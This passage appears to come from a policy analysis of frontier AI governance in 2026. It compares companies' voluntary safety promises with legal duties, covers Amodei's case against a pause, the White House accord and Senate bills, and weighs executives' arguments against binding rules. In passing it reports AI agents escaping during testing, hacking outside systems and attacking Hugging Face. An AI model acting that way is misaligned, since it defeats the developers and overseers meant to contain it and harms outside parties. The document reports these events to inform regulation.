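Musk's main contribution to this debate is still his support for the direction of Amodei's first essay. VandeHei and Allen list no statement by him or by Meta among those of 30 November. Meta's clearest link to the campaign is that Zhao, its chief scientist, signed the July letter, which is better evidence of Zhao's views than of Zuckerberg's. Their relative silence matters for the other companies too, because Amodei's second step requires the whole industry to take part, and a developer outside an agreement could catch up while the others wait.

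### Why Amodei still rejects a pause

Amodei believes careful companies can build AI safely, and he gives two other reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and the benefits of AI are too great to forgo. The second reason is personal for him because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people whom AI could have saved would die during a long pause.

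The benefits also count against slowing down, but less heavily, because a delay of months would lead to fewer deaths than a delay of many years. Whether a delay is worth it depends on how much each extra year reduces the chance of catastrophe. Someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% should be willing to wait quite a long time if waiting reduces the risk.

The point about authoritarian states is similar, because a slowdown in the United States alone also helps China catch up. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that he supports three bills meant to hold China back. The AI Futures Project adds that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones as well, since they would have weaker American models to steal or learn from. That reduces China's gain from a slowdown but doesn't eliminate it, because Chinese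 developers also make progress on their own.

Amodei calls his wider strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts a good practice and its rivals copy it to attract staff and customers. He says this works best when Anthropic is ahead, and admits that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that, by Amodei's own account, a company can also lead by example from second place. He thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low for its example to justify the extra speed. The reply is persuasive that Anthropic need not stay ahead, but less persuasive as a case for stopping completely, since a company with no current models would probably have little influence on its rivals' practices.

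### What critics say is missing

According to Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the November essay's most important omission is international coordination. This was the third step of the September plan, but it gets little attention in the essay, whose five principles are for American legislation. Amodei does praise the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report incidents. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so in his view a domestic law can't be enough.

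He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. He would then negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

Much of this disagreement depends on how long safety research will take. If a year or two is enough, as Amodei hopes, the United States might have enough of a lead to slow down for that long. If it takes ten years, no domestic measure will be enough. Nobody has a reliable estimate, which favours Lifland's side somewhat, because a country that starts negotiating early loses little if the problem turns out to be easy. An immediate pause is riskier because it would use up part of the lead before anyone knew whether China was willing to make a deal.

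Häggström objects on moral grounds to making the longer wait depend on rivals. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that, unconditionally. But if Anthropic had a 90-day lead and stopped completely, another developer would reach the same point about 90 days later, unless Anthropic's example persuaded others to stop or governments to act. Häggström belongs to a group that hopes for this effect and uses the slogan "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness".

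### Congress

President Trump dismissed the September calls to limit AI as a "conspiracy". Vice President Vance urged caution, and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, largely deferred to the White House. Democrats wanted a stronger response and held private meetings about it. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation into OpenAI. Others doubted that Congress could act. Rick Scott, a Republican senator from Florida, asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" after listing its failures on elections and the budget.

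By early December members had introduced several bills, but Congress had passed no law to slow or limit frontier development. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that Amodei's latest proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic. Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that their leaders want to pass a bill addressing public anxiety about AI. Trump could veto it, and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a binding limit on the speed of frontier development would need either his consent or many Republican votes.

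## Voluntary commitments compared with legal duties

The United States has no federal law on frontier models, so much of what American developers owe the public on catastrophic risk comes from their own promises. Some of these promises are written as strictly as anything in SB 1047. They differ from a statute mainly in who decides whether a company has complied and what happens if it hasn't.

| Promise | Main content | Who judges compliance | What follows a breach |
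|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Test models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft | Each company | No penalty |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Set risk limits, and don't develop or deploy a model that can't stay within them | Each company, against its own limits | No penalty |
| Companies' own frameworks, from 2023 | Add safeguards, or stop, at stated levels of capability | The company, sometimes with outside reviewers | No penalty, except where a law like SB 53 requires the company to follow its framework |
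| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, two layers of checks and a board committee | The company's own auditors and board, with a White House task force watching | No known penalty |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents | Each signatory | No known penalty |

### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined the following year. The companies said they would keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a large gap in the July text, which applied only to models more powerful than any already released.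 A company that matched GPT-4 without surpassing it had therefore promised nothing about that model. In September the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best.

The promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 went much further. Sixteen companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them. This promise to pause doesn't depend on rivals pausing too. But each company sets its own thresholds, so a company about to cross one can change it.

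The signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. xAI had only a draft by then and published its final version in August, with no consequence for being late. That same month, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments because it had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing details of the safety tests. Google said it had honoured them. The dispute remained unresolved because nobody had the authority to settle it.

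The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is looser than the Seoul text. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. The Next Web (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that Google and Meta did not sign. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles. The signatories promise models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

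The EU's Code of Practice is also voluntary to sign, but it belongs in a different category because the duties it explains are compulsory.

### How well the companies complied

Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They then scored each of the 16 signatories on every indicator, using evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024.

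The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, took the top six places, each with at least 60%. The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest average score, 17%. On its three indicators, the companies together earned about 8 of 48 possible points, and 11 companies, including Meta, earned none.

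A company that scored zero on a commitment in this study published no adequate evidence of keeping it, but may still have kept it. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good reason to keep the details of their security secret. Some signatories, such as Adobe and Palantir, are also not mainly developers of large models, so a promise to guard model weights suited them badly. High scores have limits too, because a company can earn the point for advancing safety research with a little research or a lot, and may have planned the work before it made the commitment.

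The study is more useful as evidence of how the promises were designed. More than a year after the first companies signed, outsiders still couldn't tell whether most of the companies were protecting their models from theft, because the White House had created no way to check. SB 53 created a legal duty concerning model security, so a state official can now ask companies questions about it that a researcher can't.

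Later in 2025, Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies' published frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Among the most common gaps were failing to quantify how much risk the company would tolerate and failing to say clearly which capabilities would make it pause. The scores measure only the written frameworks, so a careful company with a thin document would score badly. But the missing thresholds matter a great deal for the Seoul promise, because if a company never defines an intolerable level of risk, no one can show that it has exceeded that level.

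### How the promises to pause changed

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models' abilities outpaced its safety procedures, a promise Senator Sanders later quoted. The main exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent catastrophe.

In October 2024 Anthropic added a much broader exception: if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, though it would then acknowledge the risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. In May 2025, about a week before releasing a model that would need its stricter security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. There may have been good technical reasons for the change, but the timing is hard to defend,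 and a promise that the company can revise just before it applies provides little reassurance.

The February 2026 rewrite replaced Anthropic's 2023 promise before Sanders held the company to it in August. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular public reports on risk. Anthropic now promised to delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

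OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. Its revised Preparedness Framework, the company's equivalent policy, lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

A reasonable argument for such clauses is that OpenAI's refusal to release a model prevents much less harm if a rival's similar model already gives terrorists detailed help with a biological weapon. But if five companies all have this clause, one careless release can loosen the rules at all five, so the promise protects the public least when a developer is careless and protection is most needed.

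These revisions turned fairly firm promises into conditional support, the position that Amodei and Altman have both taken in public. Conditional support is more honest than keeping a promise the company expected to break, and it strengthens the case for a law, which is the obvious way to stop one careless company from setting the standard for the rest. Anthropic has mostly followed through on this. It published its plan for federal regulation four months after the rewrite, although its October draft bill was weaker. OpenAI's timing was worse, because a month before it added its clause about rivals, it had asked the Trump administration for "purely voluntary" cooperation and protection from state rules on frontier models.

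### Anthropic crosses its own threshold

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research. It applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it had not observed the necessary speed-up from current ones.

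METR had published its own findings on the company's acceleration five days earlier. It also wrote that month that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. This criticism is a good sign for outside evaluation, because METR had internal data and was willing to contradict the company. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up, so readers cannot check much of the assessment themselves.

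Under the 2025 version of the policy, if a model dramatically accelerated AI progress, Anthropic would have had to meet a much stricter security standard, find an adequate substitute or hold back. Under the rewritten policy, crossing that threshold did not automatically stop anything. Twenty days later, Amodei disclosed the delay to the next training run and the 14-day wait. Both are consistent with the new promise to delay when Anthropic is ahead and the danger is significant. But he said the delay was to allow time for work on alignment and security, so it is hard to tell whether the policy caused it.

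The announcement shows one way a promise can gain some legal force. Investors can sue over a false statement in a securities filing, and California's Attorney General is already using OpenAI's public assurances against it in court. In both cases the law punishes misleading people, so a company that openly weakens its policy faces much less legal risk.

### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House accord with Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers each company agreed to establish:

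1. controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from hacking other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. They note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before.

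The accord's weak point is that every report goes to the company. An auditor who finds that a model's controls have failed tells the board committee, and the accord relies on the directors to act. That same day the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee might have helped by giving staff someone else to tell, but directors also answer to shareholders.

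The accord has since become somewhat firmer. LaCasse reports that the White House task force and the developers agreed in early December on deadlines. Internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators are due by 31 December, and the controls and board committees by 31 January 2027. Nobody has said what happens to a company that misses a deadline.

Reactions depended on whether people saw the accord as a beginning or an end. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described David Sacks as treating it as mission accomplished. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation, though one that left questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thought that only legal liability, regulation and a change in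 the race itself would reduce the risks. The accord's text leaves room for either view, since it says only that turning the four steps into law "may make sense" eventually.

### The bill the Senate blocked that day

A few hours before the White House released the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. A single objection blocks such a request, and Senator Ted Cruz objected, as Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*. The table compares the accord with the bill as described in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

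| | The accord | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety standards | The companies, which agreed to meet regularly to develop them | An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |
| Who examines a model | Internal teams and an outside auditor | The board also gets access, at least 45 days before release |
| Who hears about an incident | The company's board committee | The government, within 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security |
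| Can the government enforce it? | No | Yes |

The bill's 45-day period would probably have delayed releases by less than 45 days. If a company already tests a finished model for 30 days and gives the government access from the first day, the bill would add only 15 days. Hassabis had proposed a similar testing period in July, lasting up to 30 days and voluntary at first.

Cruz said the bill gave too much authority to the new board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He was negotiating his own bill on catastrophic risk with Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, but that morning Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the bill might not appear before the election. Warner's co-sponsor, Brian Schatz of Hawaii, asked whether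 companies heading for the biggest stock market listings in history would regulate themselves at their shareholders' expense.

None of the companies that signed the accord appears to have taken a public position on Warner's bill. Their silence is weak evidence, because the bill didn't yet have a number and everyone could expect at least one objection, so an endorsement would have carried almost no risk and had almost no effect. Their earlier proposals are more informative. OpenAI's June blueprint would have required government testing before release, and Anthropic's June plan would have let the government block a release, which goes beyond anything Roll Call describes in Warner's bill. Both companies could therefore have supported compulsory review that day without changing their stated positions. Instead, their leaders helped publicise an agreement that the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, praised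 when reporters asked about regulation.

### Does a preference for promises reveal disbelief?

Signing the accord is poor evidence that AI executives disbelieve their own warnings. A sceptic could argue that executives who feared catastrophe would want rules with penalties instead of promises, but a leader who wanted a law could sign anyway, because refusing would not have produced one. On the day of the signing, Trump said he would "never stifle" the technology, and no safety statute was close to passing.

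Promises can also take effect sooner than laws. The 2023 White House commitments took effect immediately, while the EU's duties on general-purpose models began two years later and their enforcement a year after that. If the companies meet the accord's deadlines, they will have outside evaluators about a year before Illinois requires its first audit. Companies can also try different methods and drop the ones that fail, which Wang and colleagues count in favour of voluntary measures. The ambiguities that Anthropic found in its own policy would have been harder to fix in a statute.

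Promises can also serve as drafts of laws, as the companies' frameworks did for SB 53. An executive who sees promises this way should welcome a bill that makes them legally binding, or at least try to improve it. Anthropic did so with SB 53 and, to a lesser extent, with SB 1047.

In Seoul in May 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta promised not to deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep within limits. By the end of August, all three had opposed California's SB 1047, which would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. In 2025, California lawmakers removed mandatory outside audits from SB 53 to satisfy opponents, including a trade group to which Google and Meta belonged. A year later, both companies promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors.

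A calculation shows why this pattern is suspicious. Suppose that keeping a promise to hold back a dangerous model costs a company $1 billion, mostly in sales lost to a rival that releases a similar model. A law would hold back the rival too, cutting the loss to $200 million. It would also add $100 million in paperwork and a 5% chance of a mistaken $2 billion penalty, which costs another $100 million on average, bringing the total to $400 million.

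| (Illustrative) | Cost without the law | Cost with the law |
|---|---|---|
| Leader who means to keep the promise | $1 billion | $400 million |
| Leader who means to drop it when it becomes expensive | Nothing | $400 million |

A leader who intends to keep a promise should want a law that enforces it, unless the chance of a mistaken penalty is above 35%. Opposing such a law is therefore some evidence that the leader does not intend to keep the promise under pressure.

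The evidence is weaker for SB 1047 than the calculation suggests, because the bill did more than enforce the Seoul promise. It let a court decide what risk was unreasonable, which the Seoul promise left to the company, and it added uncapped damages. A leader could sincerely intend to respect the company's own limits and still distrust the limits a jury would set. But the Seoul promise was then narrower than it sounded, since the public had no say in where the limits were.

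A leader who doesn't intend to keep a promise may still believe in the danger. They may think AI could kill everyone, expect a careless rival to build it anyway, and plan to break the promise if that seems the only way to stay ahead. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's rewrite both allow for roughly this situation. The public can't rely on such a leader to stop, even a frightened one, so whether a promise is legally binding matters more to the public than whether the person who made it was sincere.

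## The reasons executives give against binding rules

Executives who oppose a safety law usually say that it is the wrong way to deal with the danger, and seldom that the danger is imaginary. In the talk *The White House AI Action Plan*, Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, asked AI companies to make their lobbying consistent with their public statements about safety. One way to check for this is to watch what a company does once its objection no longer applies. If it opposed a bill only because of the burden on start-ups, it should stop opposing the bill when lawmakers exempt them.

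### Which arguments are most common

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) annotated 100 news articles for *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, 75 of them Reuters reports from around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France between 2023 and 2025. Forty-nine of the articles contained arguments justifying the industry's influence over regulation. The most frequent argument was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15). Appeals to the national interest came third, ahead of arguments about competitiveness (12) and inconsistent rules (7).

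The two most common arguments are also the vaguest. They are objections to regulation as such, which no amendment could resolve, so they can't be used to test whether executives are consistent.

The exact numbers deserve some caution. Two annotators working separately chose identical labels for companies' tactics in only 21 of the 100 articles and had no labels in common for 35, though they later resolved their differences by discussion. The Reuters sample ends in March 2025, before the fight over the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, so it probably understates how often companies now complain about inconsistent rules. The researchers picked the other 25 articles because they concerned industry influence. Birhane and colleagues do not claim that any of these arguments changed a law.

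In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) studied the 10,068 responses to the 2025 consultation on the White House's AI Action Plan. They read 45 closely and used a language model to classify all of them by type of sender and outlook. After discarding 485 as off-topic or too vague, they had 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller technology firms and investors, and 9,318 from everyone else. The industry's responses largely lacked advocacy for safety, with Anthropic the main exception.

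In a trial, two language models assigned the same outlook about 85% of the time. The categories overlap, so a sentence about beating China could mark its sender as an "accelerationist" or a "national security hawk". The close reading is therefore more informative than the totals. Companies also tailor their submissions to the government that asks for them. In September 2025 the White House invited the industry to say what not to regulate, and Axios' *White House fields feedback on AI red tape* (2025) reported that the industry "embraced it fully".

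### A patchwork of state laws

OpenAI's submission to the Action Plan warned of a "patchwork of regulations that risks bogging down innovation", and Meta's warned of an "unworkable regulatory environment". The worry is reasonable for AI law as a whole, because dozens of states have passed laws on largely unrelated subjects, and a company could spend a lot on lawyers without making anyone safer.

The evidence is much thinner for catastrophic risk. Only California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws, and these are similar enough that a developer can mostly follow the strictest rule everywhere.

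The best reply is that duplication is a reason to pass one good national law, and a company can show that it wants such a law by saying what the law should require. Trade groups are often vague about those requirements. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the Computer & Communications Industry Association leading the industry's side in late November, after technology companies had lost preemption fights in the Senate and in Connecticut. Congress was then considering a floor, a national minimum that states could exceed. A floor would create common rules but leave the patchwork in place, so a company that cares mainly about uniformity has a reason to dislike it. A leader who cares mainly about catastrophe has much less reason to, because states could only make the rules stricter.

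### Science too immature for fixed rules

Amodei has made the fullest case for waiting. In the June 2026 essay that Anthropic released with its plan for regulation, he wrote that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a law written then might have created pointless work and missed the main dangers. He said Anthropic had seen this happen with its own safety policy. The least useful items on a fixed list of requirements for future models could easily end up "consuming 95% of our compliance efforts", while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list. A statute is much harder to change than a company's own policy.

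The 95% is presumably a figure of speech, and outsiders can't check the experience behind it. But the general point is plausible, and it explains Amodei's mixed feelings about SB 1047 better than a wish to avoid regulation would.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) compares some calls for more evidence with the "deny and delay" tactics of tobacco and fossil-fuel companies. It also points out that AI companies conduct or fund much of the research that regulators are supposed to wait for. Companies that produce the evidence can influence how long regulators wait for it.

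Companies might answer that regulators need their expertise. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested a similar claim in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* by extracting the citations from 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI consultations. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. This is some evidence against the fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, at least through public comments, and it slightly weakens the claim that industry knows best. But the study covers businesses of all kinds, counts citations without assessing their quality, and doesn't include what companies tell officials in private.

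Uncertainty is a good reason to leave detailed technical standards out of a law, but not to go without one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the experts Newsom appointed after his veto, recommended rules that generate evidence, an approach it called "trust but verify". Amodei supported such rules in 2025, so the comparison with tobacco is unfair to him. Liability for carelessness doesn't need settled science either, so Meta's complaint about "standards that don't exist" was much weaker once SB 1047 required only reasonable care.

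### Regulating uses instead of models

Carvão and colleagues quote Google telling the White House that autocorrect does not pose the same risks as a healthcare application in an emergency room. They also quote IBM, which wanted controls on the "specific uses of AI that pose the greatest risk", and Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, which said the government should "prohibit the harms and punish the bad actors" instead of regulating "the math that an engineer uses".

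For ordinary harms this is often right. A hospital knows its patients, its staff and what happens when the software fails, and the developer of a general model usually doesn't.

Even then, regulating only the user can reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) sets up a game between a company that develops a general model and a specialist that adapts it to a particular job. A regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both. In this game, a weak standard that binds only the specialist can make the final product less safe than no standard at all, plausibly because the developer does less safety work when it knows that the specialist will have to make up the difference. Suitable standards for both companies can improve both safety and performance. This is a theoretical result, so it doesn't show that any existing law has backfired.

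The argument is weakest on the dangers that AI executives talk about most. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped during a test, so a law about how customers use AI would not have covered the attack. A leader who fears losing control of a model should want rules that apply while the company is building and testing it. This argument is harder to reconcile with a sincere fear of extinction than any other reason in this section.

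### Open-weight models and small firms

True Ventures, another investment firm, objected to "onerous liability regimes designed to hold developers financially responsible for downstream harms", because start-ups can't afford large compliance budgets. IBM defended open-weight models on safety grounds, arguing that they let more people find and fix flaws. It added that overly restrictive rules "will only slow our ability to win this technological race".

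Lawmakers can spare start-ups most of the burden by exempting them, as SB 1047 did with its $100 million training-cost threshold. Start-ups could still suffer indirectly if a large developer stopped giving away the model they build on.

Open release is a harder problem because much of its benefit goes to people who pay the developer nothing. Suppose releasing a model is worth $300 million to its developer and $1 billion to its free users, but has a 2% chance of causing $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $400 million, so a developer that had to pay for all of it would keep the model closed, even though releasing it would leave society $900 million better off on average.

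This is a good argument against making open-weight developers pay for all damage, but it has limits. If there is a 2% chance of $100 billion in damage, the expected damage is $2 billion, and nobody should release the model. Under a reasonable-care standard, a developer that tests properly before a release usually pays nothing, which removes much of the problem. The developer would still face lawsuits and some risk of a wrong jury verdict, so some releases worth making might not happen.

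### China would overtake

In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called the argument that China will "just jump ahead" if the United States slows itself down with legislation "absolutely correct". He thought the best option, though perhaps a futile one, was to use export controls to build a lead over China and then spend part of it on safety, for example six months of a two-year lead.

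Anthropic has since written that democracies hold "a substantial lead in compute", which it attributes partly to those controls. If that is right, the United States can accept some delay without losing its lead. A year-long pause could use up most of that lead, but an annual audit or a duty to report incidents would barely slow development.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the industry promoted the idea of a race with China, and notes that Palantir, a defence contractor rather than a frontier developer, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. A commercial motive is a reason to look at what companies say about other measures that would slow China down, though it doesn't make the race argument false.

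Anthropic asked the White House to strengthen export controls on chips and add controls on certain model weights. OpenAI wanted, in TechTarget's words, to use export controls "more strategically" while promoting American AI abroad. Meta opposed export controls on open-weight models, saying the controls would "only serve to weaken U.S. interests".

Meta's position makes sense if American leadership depends on the rest of the world using American models, but much less sense if the worry is that China will have the most capable AI, since a Chinese laboratory can download an open-weight model as soon as it comes out. A company can't easily cite that worry to oppose safety rules while also opposing limits on the release of open-weight models.

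### Officials could abuse a power to block models

Amodei also expresses the fear of government most clearly. In Anthropic's June essay, he worried that AI would soon be too capable to be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies", so he wanted limits on the power to block models.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a broader case against a central regulator. It warns that the largest AI companies could capture the regulator. It also warns that people with an interest in preserving the status quo might try to use the regulator to hold AI back for reasons unrelated to safety, because AI able to do much of the work of educated people would threaten that status quo.

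Unlike most of these objections, the fear of abuse has a concrete case behind it. Within days of Anthropic's proposal, the Commerce Department restricted two of the company's models without affecting any competitor. But the department acted under export-control law and needed no statute on AI safety. Even without a new formal power, officials may interfere with a company by improvising with the powers they already have. A statute that required written findings, time limits and a quick hearing would at least give the company more protection than it had in June. The fear of abuse is therefore a weak reason to reject the power, though it does justify drafting it carefully.

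### What happened when the obstacle went away

| Objection | What removed or weakened it | What followed | Does it fit a fear of catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchwork | Federal plans that combine preemption with duties | OpenAI accepted compulsory federal testing in June 2026, 15 months after asking for a voluntary system | Yes, if the company wants a strong national law |
| Immature science | Clear evidence of danger in 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI asked for stricter rules | Yes, until the evidence arrives |
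| Uses, not models | Escapes during testing | OpenAI asked for "capability-based" rules | Poorly |
| Small firms | Exemptions based on training cost or revenue | Meta and Google still opposed SB 1047 | Poorly, once start-ups are exempt |
| Open-weight release | A reasonable-care standard, in part | Meta still opposed SB 1047 | Only if the leader thinks openness makes AI safer |
| China | Export controls, in part | Amodei now backs slowing down but still rejects a pause | Yes |
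| Abuse of power | Time limits and hearings in the FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft bill asked for more protection | Yes |

A company with three objections may reasonably stay opposed after lawmakers deal with one of them, so a single failure on this test means little. Meta, for instance, had objected to SB 1047 over missing standards and open models as well as the burden on developers.

In 2024, critics of SB 1047 warned that it would hurt start-ups. A year later, three trade associations attacked SB 53 partly because its revenue threshold left out small companies with dangerous models. Different people made these complaints, and both can be true. But if opponents object when a law might hurt small firms and again when it exempts them, lawmakers have little reason to expect that changing the threshold will win their support.

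The proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws was a useful test of the complaint about a patchwork of rules, because it would have removed the patchwork without putting a safety duty in its place. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta reportedly urged the Senate to pass it. Amodei opposed it, although he shared the concerns behind it about inconsistent laws and competition with China. "I am sympathetic to these concerns," he wrote, in a passage quoted in *In 10 years, all bets are off*. Someone who fears catastrophe might accept weaker state laws in return for a federal law, but it is hard to see why they would give up the state laws without getting one.

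OpenAI's record on this has improved. Its 2026 blueprint paired preemption with compulsory testing, as one would expect if the company really objected to fifty different sets of state rules. But the blueprint came two years after its letter opposing SB 1047, which suggests that this was not its only objection, although the evidence of danger and the politics had both changed by then.

The FRONTIER Act would override state frontier safety laws and impose real duties instead, so it should have been another test of the large developers. Their positions on it are poorly documented, so it can't yet be used as evidence for or against them.

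Anthropic has the best record on the argument that the science is too immature for binding rules, because it said in March 2025 that evidence of critical national security risks would change its mind. In June 2026 Amodei pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking abilities had alarmed security experts, and wrote that "now the risks are clearly here". He called for compulsory testing the same day, a month before the Hugging Face attack made such calls common. Anthropic deserves somewhat less credit because the draft bill that his staff circulated in October was weaker than the June plan.

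The argument about China has had no comparable test. The United States has restricted chip sales to China without stopping them, so nobody knows whether American developers would accept a pause if their country had a very large lead. Amodei's proposal to spend six months of a two-year lead on safety suggests that he would accept some delay. But in November 2026 he still cited the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first as a reason not to pause. If he said how large a lead would be enough, it would be easier to tell whether the United States could ever reach it.

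### Leaders who never shared the fear

This test is mainly useful for leaders who have warned of catastrophe. Zuckerberg didn't sign the extinction statement, and Meta told the White House that open-source AI was "the foundation of continued U.S. leadership". If he thinks extinction is unlikely and free models lower prices and spread opportunity, he has reason to oppose a law that makes releasing them riskier. Meta's opposition to SB 1047 and its spending on state elections match that view. They may also serve Meta's commercial interests, but an outsider can't separate the two motives when both would lead to the same actions.

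Andreessen Horowitz was even more direct when it complained to the White House of "onerous regulatory hoops based on speculative fear", which amounts to saying that the danger is unproven. Critics can't fairly accuse the firm of failing to act on a fear it doesn't have. The right response is evidence about the risk, such as the escapes of 2026, and the firm's reaction to that evidence is a better test of its good faith than its reaction to any amendment.

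Meta is a slightly less clear case because it has promised to stop developing any model whose critical risks it can't reduce. It can sincerely make that promise while believing such a model is far off. But a company that expects never to reach that threshold should also expect a law enforcing the threshold to burden it very little, so its low estimate of the danger doesn't explain why it would resist such a law.

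## Limits on rivals and limits on oneself

Executives of frontier developers have also asked for strict rules, and critics suspect them of choosing rules that would hurt competitors more than themselves. Support for such a rule is poor evidence that an executive would accept limits on their own company. The suspicion is much more plausible for some proposals than for others, depending on which companies they would have burdened.

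### Altman's licence

On 16 May 2023, Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency license any AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities" and have the power to take the licence away (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Models would have to pass specific tests before release, for instance on whether they could copy themselves and escape. Independent experts would audit the results.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked where stricter regulation should begin. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, but he would prefer one based on abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents or manipulating people's beliefs. He wanted lighter rules for start-ups, researchers and open-source projects below the threshold, saying, "The regulatory pressure should be on us, it should be on Google."

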